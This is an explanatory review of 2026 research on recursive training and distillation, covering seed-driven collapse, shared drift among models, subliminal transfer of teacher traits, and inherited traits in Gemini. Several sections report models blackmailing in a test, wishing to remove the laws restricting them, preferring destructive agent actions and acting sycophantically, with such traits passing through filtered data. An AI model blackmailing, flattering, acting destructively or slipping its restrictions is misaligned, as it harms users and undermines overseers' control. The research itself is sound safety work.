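The settings used to generate text can also create a preference that no model had at the start. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a very fast form of collapse to the way experimenters reuse random numbers.

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. vLLM, a program that runs language models, picks each word by drawing a random number for every word in the vocabulary and choosing the word with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one seed for a batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position. For example, if a word has a 5 per cent chance at some position in every text and draws 0.01, it will appear there in 83 per cent of the texts, even if the prompts are very different.

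The next model trains on these texts and gives the word a higher probability. If the researcher reuses the seed, the word gets 0.01 again and appears even more often.

Liu and Han tested eight models with one to four billion weights, each in its own restarted chain, passing 2,100 texts from each generation to the next. For two of the models, they tried every combination of sharing or not sharing the random numbers across texts and repeating or not repeating them across generations. The table shows the number of distinct four-word sequences in generation 3 as a share of all four-word sequences. This share was at least 0.98 in generation 0.

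| Same numbers for every text | Same numbers in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The fast collapse happened only with both sharing and repetition. With both, seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38. The same seven stayed at 0.98 or higher when every text had its own seed.

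The phrase that took over one StableLM-2-1.6B chain began as a string of capitalised words that appeared in none of the prompts. The shared random numbers put it into two texts of generation 0, and by generation 3 it was in every text. When Liu and Han had the generation-3 model write with a separate seed for each text, the phrase still appeared in 46 per cent of them, because it had become part of the model's weights. Someone who saw only the end of this chain might think the model had always been inclined to write the phrase.

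Liu and Han found the same use of seeds in the published code of an earlier study by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, which trained Google's Gemma-2-27B on its own output. In the data released for one round, three quarters of the texts occurred between 54 and 60 times, close to the 64 copies that one call to vLLM would produce. They do not claim to know how much this affected the study's results, and they did not check other studies. The effect did not appear in Liu and Han's own chains at a temperature of 0.7. It also cannot explain Shumailov and colleagues' result if their program used ordinary beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation without drawing random numbers.

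With separate seeds, five of the eight models still drifted, but slowly: the two StableLM models, Minitron-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B. By generation 3 their texts were longer and harder to predict for an older model, GPT-2-large, whose perplexity on them was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. Liu and Han also ran a continued chain for StableLM-2-1.6B. Its scores matched those of the restarted chain at generation 3 and stayed level to generation 5.

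Three models became incoherent even with separate seeds. Granite-3.3-2B produced strings of unrelated words by generation 2 and long runs of brackets and punctuation by generation 3. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B drifted more slowly into word lists and sudden changes of language. The count of four-word sequences did not reveal this incoherence, because nonsense can be highly varied. Liu and Han ran most of these chains only once and did not test whether another training procedure would have kept the three models coherent.

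### Eight models drifting together

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, studied how models affect one another by training eight small models from six organisations on a shared pool of text. In each of five generations, every model wrote continuations of short human prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on the combined 2,100 texts. They gave every text its own seed.

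When all eight models contributed equally, they changed in almost the same direction. Liu and Han used software that represents each model's texts as a point, so that similar texts lie close together. Each model's movement agreed with that of the other seven at 0.97 on average, where 1 means identical directions. All the models used fewer function words, such as "the", "of" and "to", and the rate fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Words became longer, and late in a text the models often produced chains of loosely related words. None began repeating itself.

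Liu and Han then tested whether a single model that writes most of the pool pulls the others towards its own style. They chose Phi-2, a Microsoft model whose initial texts differed most from the rest, and gave it 28, 50 or 90 per cent of the pool. They compared each model's position with the path it had followed when all eight contributed equally, measuring how far it lagged behind on that path (delay) and how far it had moved away from it (departure). To allow for chance, they subtracted the delay and departure between two equal-share runs with different seeds.

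When Phi-2 wrote 90 per cent of the pool, the group was 2.7 generations behind in one run and 2.5 in the other, and this delay accounted for 72 and 64 per cent of the remaining difference. When Phi-2 wrote half the pool, the group was 0.75 and 1.3 generations behind, and delay and departure from the path accounted for about equal parts of the difference. Whatever share Phi-2 wrote, the other models came no closer to its text than they did with equal shares. At 90 per cent they ended farther from it, although they left the path more in the direction of Phi-2 than of any other model. This tendency towards Phi-2 disappeared when Liu and Han used a different program to compare texts.

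Phi-2 slowed the group's drift because it hardly drifted when it learned mostly from its own text, so it kept supplying text like that of early generations. SmolLM2 slowed the drift less when it wrote half the pool, and Qwen3-1.7B did not slow it at all. The other models could not gradually absorb Phi-2's habits because each restarted from its own base weights in every generation. Liu and Han suspect that a dominant supplier would have a stronger influence in a chain where models kept their weights from one generation to the next.

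Human text slowed the group too. Liu and Han took the pool in which Phi-2 wrote half the text and replaced a quarter or half of the pool with fresh excerpts from human books and web pages. After five generations, the models had drifted 20 and 42 per cent less than without the human text, which put them 0.7 and 1.7 generations behind. Nearly all the difference was delay, so the models were still moving along the same path. Liu and Han ran each human-text condition only once, and five generations are too few to show whether outside data changes where the models end up.

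### Does a common direction imply a common prior?

Eight models from six organisations drifted in the same direction. This may reflect shared expectations, since their developers trained them on broadly similar human text, but all eight also wrote under the same settings. These included a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of any word the text has already used, and a frequency penalty, which lowers it further with each use. The penalties affect function words most, because a text repeats them more than any other words.

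Liu and Han removed both penalties and ran the equal-share pool again. The models now started at 302 function words per thousand, and the rate rose in each of the next four generations. The models also began to repeat themselves, and by generation 4 the filter for repetitive text was rejecting about half of their output. Changing two settings had reversed the drift, so the original direction came from the writing procedure. The new direction might be closer to the models' own tendencies, but it rests on one run, and Liu and Han still cut every text short and filtered out repetition.

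The slow drift and the incoherence in *Break Step* have the same problem, because Liu and Han used both penalties there too. Their three incoherent models at least show that the same settings do not produce the same result in every model.

The results from Guo and colleagues more strongly suggest that the learners have a real bias towards simple patterns. Structure rose and then fell at all three temperatures they tried, and verbs became more regular in three languages, which chance alone would not cause. However, the temperature affected how far the chains had moved by generation 10. The agreement between LLaMA-2 and Mistral is weaker evidence, because the researchers trained both models with the same procedure and generated text from them under the same settings.

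The fact that models drift together is only weak evidence that they share a prior. The evidence would be stronger if the drift persisted under larger changes to the writing settings and ended where an independent measurement of the base model's expectations predicted. None of these studies made that measurement.

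## What does a student model inherit from its teacher in one round of training?

When a developer distils one model into another, the student learns from the teacher's answers and may also pick up traits the developer didn't want, such as a readiness to threaten people. The developer can delete the answers that show such a trait, but experiments published in 2026 found that this often fails, sometimes because nothing in the answers is visibly connected with the trait, and sometimes because the remaining answers are enough to bring it back.

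### Owls in lists of numbers

The best-known experiment is in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They used a program to discard any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked about its favourite animal, the student now favoured owls too. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, also occurred when the teacher wrote code or steps of reasoning instead of numbers.

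In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned the teachers on 90 short exchanges about owls, and the teachers then mentioned owls in every answer to 20 test questions about animals. Students trained only on the teachers' numbers mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the original model in none of 300. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because much of their output passed the filter, so the effect might be weaker with a typical teacher.

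Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher that favoured harmful actions. Hughes (2026), in the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that its students acquired violent tendencies from data with no references to violence. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured how a similar effect depends on the amount of data. They gave a teacher an evil character, had it write examples unrelated to that character, and tested the students on 300 prompts. Students gave unsafe answers 10.7 per cent of the time after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7 per cent after 40,000, compared with 2.0 per cent for a control. When asked for a wish, the student trained on 10,000 examples answered that it would end poverty, while the one trained on 40,000 answered that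 it would eliminate the laws that restricted it.

When Dong and colleagues held the total amount of training constant, the teacher's trait became clearer in the student only as the number of different examples grew. Repeating the same examples did not make it clearer. Training on more different examples (a wider bottleneck) therefore passes on more of the teacher, including traits that nobody can see in the text.

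With little data, the student's preferences seemed to depend partly on its own expectations. A teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions, and preferences for various plants became preferences for ferns or roses. The teacher's preferred animal stood out from all the alternatives for only two of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. This resembles a Bayesian learner who stays near her prior until the evidence is strong enough, although the researchers did not measure the students' priors.

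### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher started with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher (as summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026).

A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a matrix that records how the model's outputs for a given prompt respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jδ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

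Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, one multiplies the two together, weight by weight, and adds up the results:

δ · Δ = η |Jδ|²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's change points at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for this prompt, in which case the student does not change. This holds whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher acquired its preference through a small training step on text that praises owls, a student that imitates the teacher's numbers will also become slightly better at predicting such text, or at least no worse.

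The argument fails when the two models start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then also reflects every other difference between them, so training to close that gap may change the student in ways unrelated to owls.

Even when the teacher and student share a starting point, the theorem covers only a small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that holds near that point, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the same agreement in later steps. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, which may be too small to change any of the student's answers.

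In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why students inherit some traits and not others. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in some direction. An instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect on a model as a certain steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the corresponding vector to the original model did not make it prefer the animal, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

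### Teachers with a different base model

In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, transmission required a teacher and student with the same base model or closely matched behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. A teacher trained to count letters in words improved its student's counting through answers to unrelated instructions, but a student with a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron, did not improve. It counted correctly 9.8 per cent of the time before training and 9.5 per cent after.

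Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to the limit. They used Pythia-160M, a very small model that exists in several versions, and OLMo-1B, a larger model with a different architecture. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers under many settings, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control, and the median increase in probability among those students.

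| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares were well above chance, so a shared base is not necessary. But the effect was usually tiny without one, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

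The gap between same-model and cross-model pairs shrank in another experiment, where the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. The preference passed between models with different starting weights, and pairs with the same starting weights had no consistent advantage. The probabilities for animal names carried much of this preference. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from training in a related experiment, transfer dropped sharply.

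Ordinary prose can also transmit more than numbers can. The LessWrong post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing a positive attitude to Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. All models trained on human writing share the meanings of words, so a faint association that survives a filter can affect a student from another company, but the association between owls and particular numbers is mostly specific to one network.

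### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r is the number of columns in B. A low rank allows only simple corrections.

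Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that students picked up a teacher's preference most strongly at intermediate LoRA ranks. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

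The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. When Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student named the wolf only 12.9 per cent of the time. They concluded that the effect is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on behaviour.

Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only when training was low-rank and used an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's changes separately. They considered both conditions part of the mechanism. The signal along the steering vector is small but consistent, and without an adaptive optimiser, a few weights with very large changes drown it out.

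Other experiments contradict both requirements. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference through a steering vector optimised for the purpose, instead of an instruction. The preference reached the student under full fine-tuning, and also under a plain optimiser once they had searched for suitable settings. They also cite a result that transmission occurs at every LoRA rank if the researcher adjusts the learning rate and the amount of data. Tang and colleagues observed transmission with full fine-tuning and a plain optimiser together, in Pythia-160M.

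These results show that subliminal learning can occur without LoRA, but the effect may still be fragile. Researchers who obtained it without LoRA mostly used a stronger signal in the teacher or settings tuned to produce it, and a developer's ordinary settings might not produce the effect.

### Hereditary traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team studied inheritance under more realistic conditions in a series of informal posts from June 2026. The team gave Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team reported that the two groups scored very similarly on tests of safety, cheating and behaviour in moral dilemmas. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour therefore seems to come from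 pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The team warned that this might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

Since supervised fine-tuning often uses answers from an earlier model, the team suspected that some unwanted behaviour came from the teacher. It chose three traits that Gemini showed and some other models did not:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The team measured it with 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
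- Blackmail is a threat to expose compromising information, in a modified version of a test that the team called highly contrived.
- Negative emotion is the distress a model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Another model rated its intensity from 0 to 10.

To find out where the traits came from, the team changed the teacher and kept everything else the same. It collected four sets of answers to 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model. One set was the official answers in that data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

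Flash showed date confusion and blackmail when it learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from Olmo's data. When Kimi or GLM was the teacher, Flash's scores also moved toward the teacher's. The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

Negative emotion behaved differently. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, but it hardly depended on who had answered them.

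### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team then trained Flash on a mix of the two sets of answers, using Gemini's for some prompts and Olmo's for the rest. When it assigned prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, but a small share of Gemini answers was enough to produce blackmail.

Next it looked for small groups of prompts that mattered more than others. Two stood out: the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, for date confusion, and the 540 where either model role-played, for blackmail. The table shows what happened to each trait.

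| Answers in the small group | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Deleted | Gemini | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo | No |

Replacing Gemini's answers to the small group of prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Gemini's other answers, which did not mention dates or involve role-play, were enough to produce the trait as long as nothing contradicted them.

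Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails in this test because it tends to role-play, and that the student learns this tendency from role-play answers, even ones that don't involve blackmail. Unexpectedly, blackmail also increased when the student was trained on Gemini's answers to 89 safety-related prompts that one of the models had refused, which made up less than 1 per cent of the data.

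The team doubts that subliminal learning explains these results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The Pythia experiments weaken that argument a little, because some transfer occurred between models with different weights. The swaps provide a better argument against subliminal learning. If Gemini's answers carried the trait regardless of their subject, the more than 9,000 that remained after a swap should still have passed it on, but replacing about one answer in twenty was enough to remove blackmail.

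The same difference between replacing and deleting appears in research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave more widely. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), rewriting 1,712 bad answers reduced misalignment from 28.5 to 19.5 per cent, while deleting them reduced it only to 26.8. With a smaller share of rewritten answers, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

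Filtering the training data more carefully does not necessarily stop a student from inheriting unwanted behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned a preference for destructive actions from 1,200 records of a teacher's work, which the researchers had already filtered by keyword. A language model then rechecked the records and found only one to remove. The students' rate of destructive actions averaged 35.5 per cent without this second check and 41.8 per cent with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

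### A replication with open models

The Gemini experiments used models and training methods that outsiders cannot inspect, but a later, equally informal replication used models that anyone can download. Each teacher answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. The student came from a different developer than the teachers, which makes subliminal learning unlikely.

In the experiment on negative emotion, the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B and the student was Qwen3.5-9B, a base model from Alibaba. Before training, a judge model removed every answer with any trace of negative emotion. The student still scored 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion, which was mild but higher than the score of a control student taught by a Llama model. Combining several passes of the judge removed about twice as many answers but lowered the score only to 0.63.

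Blackmail did not transfer at all from Gemma 4 31B to the same Qwen student, but it did transfer to Nemotron, which had already received chatbot training. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5 to 26 per cent, and it was still 26 per cent without the 844 prompts related to role-play. When Qwen's chat model answered those prompts instead, the rate was 8.7 per cent.

The replication covered a trait that the Gemini experiments had not. Qwen3.5-9B denies many documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A small Llama student trained on its answers denied about 35 per cent of the facts in a test, up from 1 per cent before training. A filter for China-related content had removed only four answers, so the trait must have come from answers on other subjects, perhaps on politics in general. Adding 660 questions about China with honest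 answers from Gemma reduced the rate to about 5 per cent.

The replication did not test date confusion, because none of the teachers that the researcher tried showed it.

### What fills the gap

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for why filtering works so poorly. The table compares them with the evidence from the swaps and the replication.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the student generalises from them. | Possible for all three traits |
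| The answers contain hidden signals. | Unlikely, for the reasons above |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and behaves as it read in pretraining that Gemini does. | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The answers as a whole best fit an assistant that also has the trait. | Possible, with mild support from the random mixtures |
| The training prompts do not settle how to behave, so the student falls back on pretraining. | Possible for negative emotion |
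| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them. | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, which changed with the teacher |
| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever the fine-tuning data. | Contradicted for date confusion and blackmail by the students trained on Olmo's data |

In the replication, the researcher also tested the third explanation by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion.

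The fourth explanation comes from the persona selection model, which describes training as a search for the kind of assistant that would have written all the data. This is close to Bayesian inference over characters, with a prior from pretraining, and it explains why deleting and replacing can have such different effects.

Suppose a student model assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses about the assistant it is imitating, that it is prone to role-play and that it is not. In this invented example, Gemini's role-play answers are 100 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and all its other answers together are 20 times as probable. The odds in favour of the role-player are then 2,000 to one. Deleting the role-play answers reduces the odds to 20 to one, or a probability of 95 per cent. Replacing them with answers that are 100 times as probable under the second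 hypothesis reduces the odds to one to five, or 17 per cent. Replacement lowers the probability further because it adds evidence against the trait as well as removing evidence for it.

In this example, the student's prior is neutral and the remaining answers determine the outcome. The same seems to hold for date confusion and blackmail, since the pretrained Flash showed neither trait after learning from Olmo's data.

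The results for negative emotion better support the idea that a student falls back on its pretraining. After both models had trained on the same Olmo data, the pretrained Flash model expressed significantly more negative emotion than Olmo's base model. If few of the prompts show how an assistant should react to repeated criticism, each model may rely on expectations from pretraining. But the team was unsure whether the higher level in the ordinary Gemini models came from such a gap in the training data or from frustrated answers to prompts that only Gemini's own data contains.

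The team calls its results preliminary. The researchers guessed which groups of prompts might matter, so they may have missed others. Olmo is also a poor comparison for blackmail, since it probably couldn't notice the opportunity. The team did not try replacing the answers to Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts, which would have tested its explanations on the data that produced the traits.

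## Does an inherited trait last over many rounds?

A student that picks up a love of owls from its teacher can then teach another student. The preference should fade along the chain if each round passes on only part of it, but a small quirk could come to dominate later models if each round strengthens it. Two studies from 2026 tested this by planting traits in models and following them for many generations. Vo and colleagues followed the owl preference through students that saw only numbers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) followed seven traits that were plainly visible in the training text.

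### Ten generations of number lists

Vo and colleagues built three restarted chains from Qwen2.5-7B, each beginning with a teacher trained to favour owls, the only model in the chain that they trained on text about owls. The teacher continued 30,000 random number sequences, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations that passed the numbers-only filter. That student then continued number sequences to train the next fresh copy, and so on up to generation 10.

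To measure the preference, the researchers asked 20 new questions, such as which animal a podcast should cover, and used a keyword screen to count the answers that mentioned owls. An annotator checked 340 answers and agreed with the screen on every one.

The other measure was a probe of the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a prompt. The researchers averaged the difference between the teachers' activations and the original model's to get a direction, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. They scored each chain with a direction computed only from the other two chains' teachers, so a student could not score highly just by sharing its own teacher's peculiarities.

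| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's number lists that passed the filter | 65.7% | 96.5% | 86.7% |
| Answers mentioning owls, teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers mentioning owls, generation 1 | 53.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Answers mentioning owls, generation 10 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| Probe, generation 1, as a share of the teacher's value | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| Probe, generation 10, as a share of the teacher's value | 58% | 58% | 56% |

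Across the three chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6 per cent at generation 1 to 21.1 per cent at generation 10. Most of the drop came in the first step, which differs from the others because the teacher had learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers.

These three chains probably overstate the effect, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers based on how many of their number lists passed the filter. Eight teachers trained the same way all mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent.

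The researchers also ran a chain from the teacher at the bottom of that range. This teacher mostly answered in words when asked for numbers, which left 444 usable examples. Its first student mentioned owls in 2 of 60 answers, about as rarely as the original model on the same questions, and the chain died out. To check whether the shortage of data caused this, they trained students on 444 examples drawn from the first chain's data. These students mentioned owls 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for a student trained on all the data.

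Some teachers' numbers evidently transmit the preference better than others', so the amount of data does not explain everything. One teacher's 4,467 surviving lists produced a student that mentioned owls in 1 of 60 answers, while the same number of lists from the first chain's teacher produced students that did so in 15 per cent of answers.

### How fast the preference faded

In the two-language example, the chain's distance from its prior shrinks by the same factor in every generation. The original Qwen model never mentioned owls, so the share of owl answers is itself the distance from where the chain should end. Between generations 1 and 10, the average factor was

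(21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

Each student therefore kept about 90 per cent of its predecessor's rate, and the preference halved every six or seven generations. If this continued, owls would appear in about 7 per cent of answers at generation 20 and 2 or 3 per cent at generation 30.

The decline may be slowing, however. Each generation of students kept 86 per cent of the previous generation's rate up to generation 5 and 93 per cent afterwards, but the individual figures are noisy because each model gave only 60 answers. The slowing is clearer in the probe, which at one of the later layers kept 95.5 per cent of its value per generation at first and 98.5 per cent later. By generation 10 it stood at 57.5 per cent of the teacher's value, compared with 49 per cent if it had kept losing 4.5 per cent each generation.

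Vo and colleagues found that the probe's value closely follows a power law. It is proportional to k^(−0.11) at generation k, so it falls by about 7 per cent each time the chain doubles in length. When they fitted the curve to the first seven generations, it predicted the next three to within 0.2 percentage points. If the trend continued, the probe would be at 51 per cent of the teacher's value at generation 30 and 45 per cent at generation 100.

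A chain with many hypotheses can slow down like this. For a finite number of hypotheses, and samplers that meet the theorem's conditions, the average distance of any measured quantity from its long-run value after n generations has the form

c₁λ₁ⁿ + c₂λ₂ⁿ + c₃λ₃ⁿ + …

where each λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Two hypotheses give a single term, hence a constant rate. With more hypotheses, the terms with small λ vanish early and leave those that fade slowly. Suppose that at generation 1 the probe's value consists of 15 points that shrink by 30 per cent per generation and 60 points that shrink by 0.5 per cent. The total is then 62 at generation 5 and 58 at generation 10, close to the measured values. At generation 30 it is 52, almost the same as the power law gives, and only much later do the two clearly separate, with 37 against 45 at generation 100.

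So many hypotheses could explain the slowing, but this is weak evidence that the students are Bayesian. A sum of two such terms has four adjustable numbers and can fit almost any smooth curve that flattens out. It also has a rival that needs no prior at all. In the simplified account of subliminal learning, a student that imitates a teacher whose weights differ from the base by δ changes its own weights by ηJᵀJδ. In a restarted chain, the next student starts from the same base and imitates that smaller change, so after n rounds the change is

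(ηJᵀJ)ⁿ δ

The matrix shrinks some parts of δ much more than others. The parts that the number lists transmit poorly disappear in the first rounds while the others last longer, which again gives a sum of terms that fade at different rates. This calculation treats each round of training as one small step and assumes that J stays the same. Under these assumptions, imperfect copying alone can produce the observed curve.

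The amount of data might also have changed along the chain. Chazelle and Wang (2016, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*) proved that Bayesian learners can preserve a language indefinitely if each generation trains for slightly longer than the last. Vo and colleagues trained each student on every list that passed the filter, so the number of lists could vary. If later models produced words less often than the first teacher did, their students would have had more data and lost less of the trait. In the second chain this could have made only a little difference, because 96.5 per cent of the teacher's lists already passed.

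Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference keeps fading or levels off. A curve that levels off at 23 per cent fits the share of owl answers somewhat better than one that falls to zero, but Vo and colleagues treat this only as a possibility because the ten points depend on one another. Levelling off would matter a good deal for the theory, because the original model almost certainly gives owl answers less than 1.3 per cent of the time, so a restarted chain that stayed near 20 per cent would not be returning to its prior.

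### A preference the model does not show

At generation 10, the probe value was still more than half its starting value, while owl answers had fallen to a fifth. One plausible reason is that a model names an owl only when its preference for owls is stronger than its preference for any other animal, so a moderate weakening of that preference can eliminate most of the owl answers.

Vo and colleagues trained every model in the chains with Qwen's default system prompt. When they replaced it with an empty one, the three students at generation 10 mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, although the probe was still positive on every question, at 26 to 29 per cent of the teachers' values. The teachers still talked about owls in 75 to 87 per cent of answers with the empty prompt.

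Without the prompt, students at generation 1 had already mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers, so the length of the chain had little to do with the absence of owls. Vo and colleagues think the students learned to associate the preference with the default prompt. This agrees with the earlier finding by Nief and colleagues that a student's preference for wolves largely disappeared without the system prompt used in training.

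A positive probe reading alone does not prove that a model has the preference. The chain that died out also gave positive readings under the default prompt, at 15 to 18 per cent of its teacher's value. The researchers therefore ran a steering test. They took the average difference in activations between a generation-10 student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations at one of its last layers. The original model, which otherwise never mentioned owls, then mentioned them in 18.9 per cent of its answers with an empty system prompt. The same procedure with a student from the chain that died out, or from a control chain with no planted preference, produced no owls. The added difference was nearly as large as the layer's normal activations, so the test shows that the student's changes can produce the preference, but not how close an ordinary conversation would come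 to triggering it.

A developer who tests a model in one setting can therefore miss a trait that appears in another. Finding the trait by examining the model's internals is also hard without knowing what to look for, because the probe depended on the original teachers. Directions that the researchers built from the original model alone worked much less well, and one gave positive readings even though it compared two sets of questions about dolphins and should have had nothing to do with owls. Nobody has yet tested whether a model that never shows the preference under any prompt can still pass it on.

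### Seven traits in plain sight

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. For example, rounding 47 to the nearest ten gives 50, and rounding again still gives 50. If fine-tuning a model on its own output were idempotent, each generation after the first round would behave like the last. There would be no steady amplification, in which every round strengthens the model's tendencies until they become extreme.

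Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples, written by another language model, that showed a trait. This model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal problems, and they then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those answers. Unlike the number lists, the answers displayed the trait openly. The main models in this part were Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 on trait strength and coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score was at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

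For three of the traits, they repeated the experiment with free-form documents instead of chat answers. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model two answers to the same question and trains it to favour one. The favoured answer came from the previous generation and the rejected one from the original model. They ran this version as both a restarted and a continued chain.

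| Trait | Restarted chains | Continued chains with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Superstitious optimism ("lucky") | Mostly held or faded, grew at a few settings | Grew, in some runs to an extreme |
| Mystical, emotional tone ("bliss") | Mostly held or faded, grew at a few settings | Grew strongly |
| Hopelessness | Grew at some settings, collapsed at neighbouring ones | Not tested |
| Sycophancy (praising whatever the user plans) | Grew at some settings, collapsed at neighbouring ones | Not tested |
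| Misalignment (reckless financial advice) | Held or faded, apart from 2 document runs | Barely grew |
| Pessimism about Nvidia shares | Held or faded, apart from 5 document runs | Not tested |
| Misanthropy | Did not grow with DPO | Grew moderately |

The trait grew in only 12 of the 270 document runs. In the chat experiments, a trait usually held steady when each generation wrote enough examples. The mystical tone, for instance, stayed at roughly the same strength with 250 or 1,000 examples per generation, and in some chains it lasted for at least 20 rounds.

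A trait that holds for 20 rounds can still be drifting back toward the prior. In the two-language example, a chain of samplers who each hear ten utterances has a half-life of about 290 generations, so it would look idempotent over 20. The title of Roe and colleagues' paper also covers two different outcomes, since a trait that fades is changing with each round.

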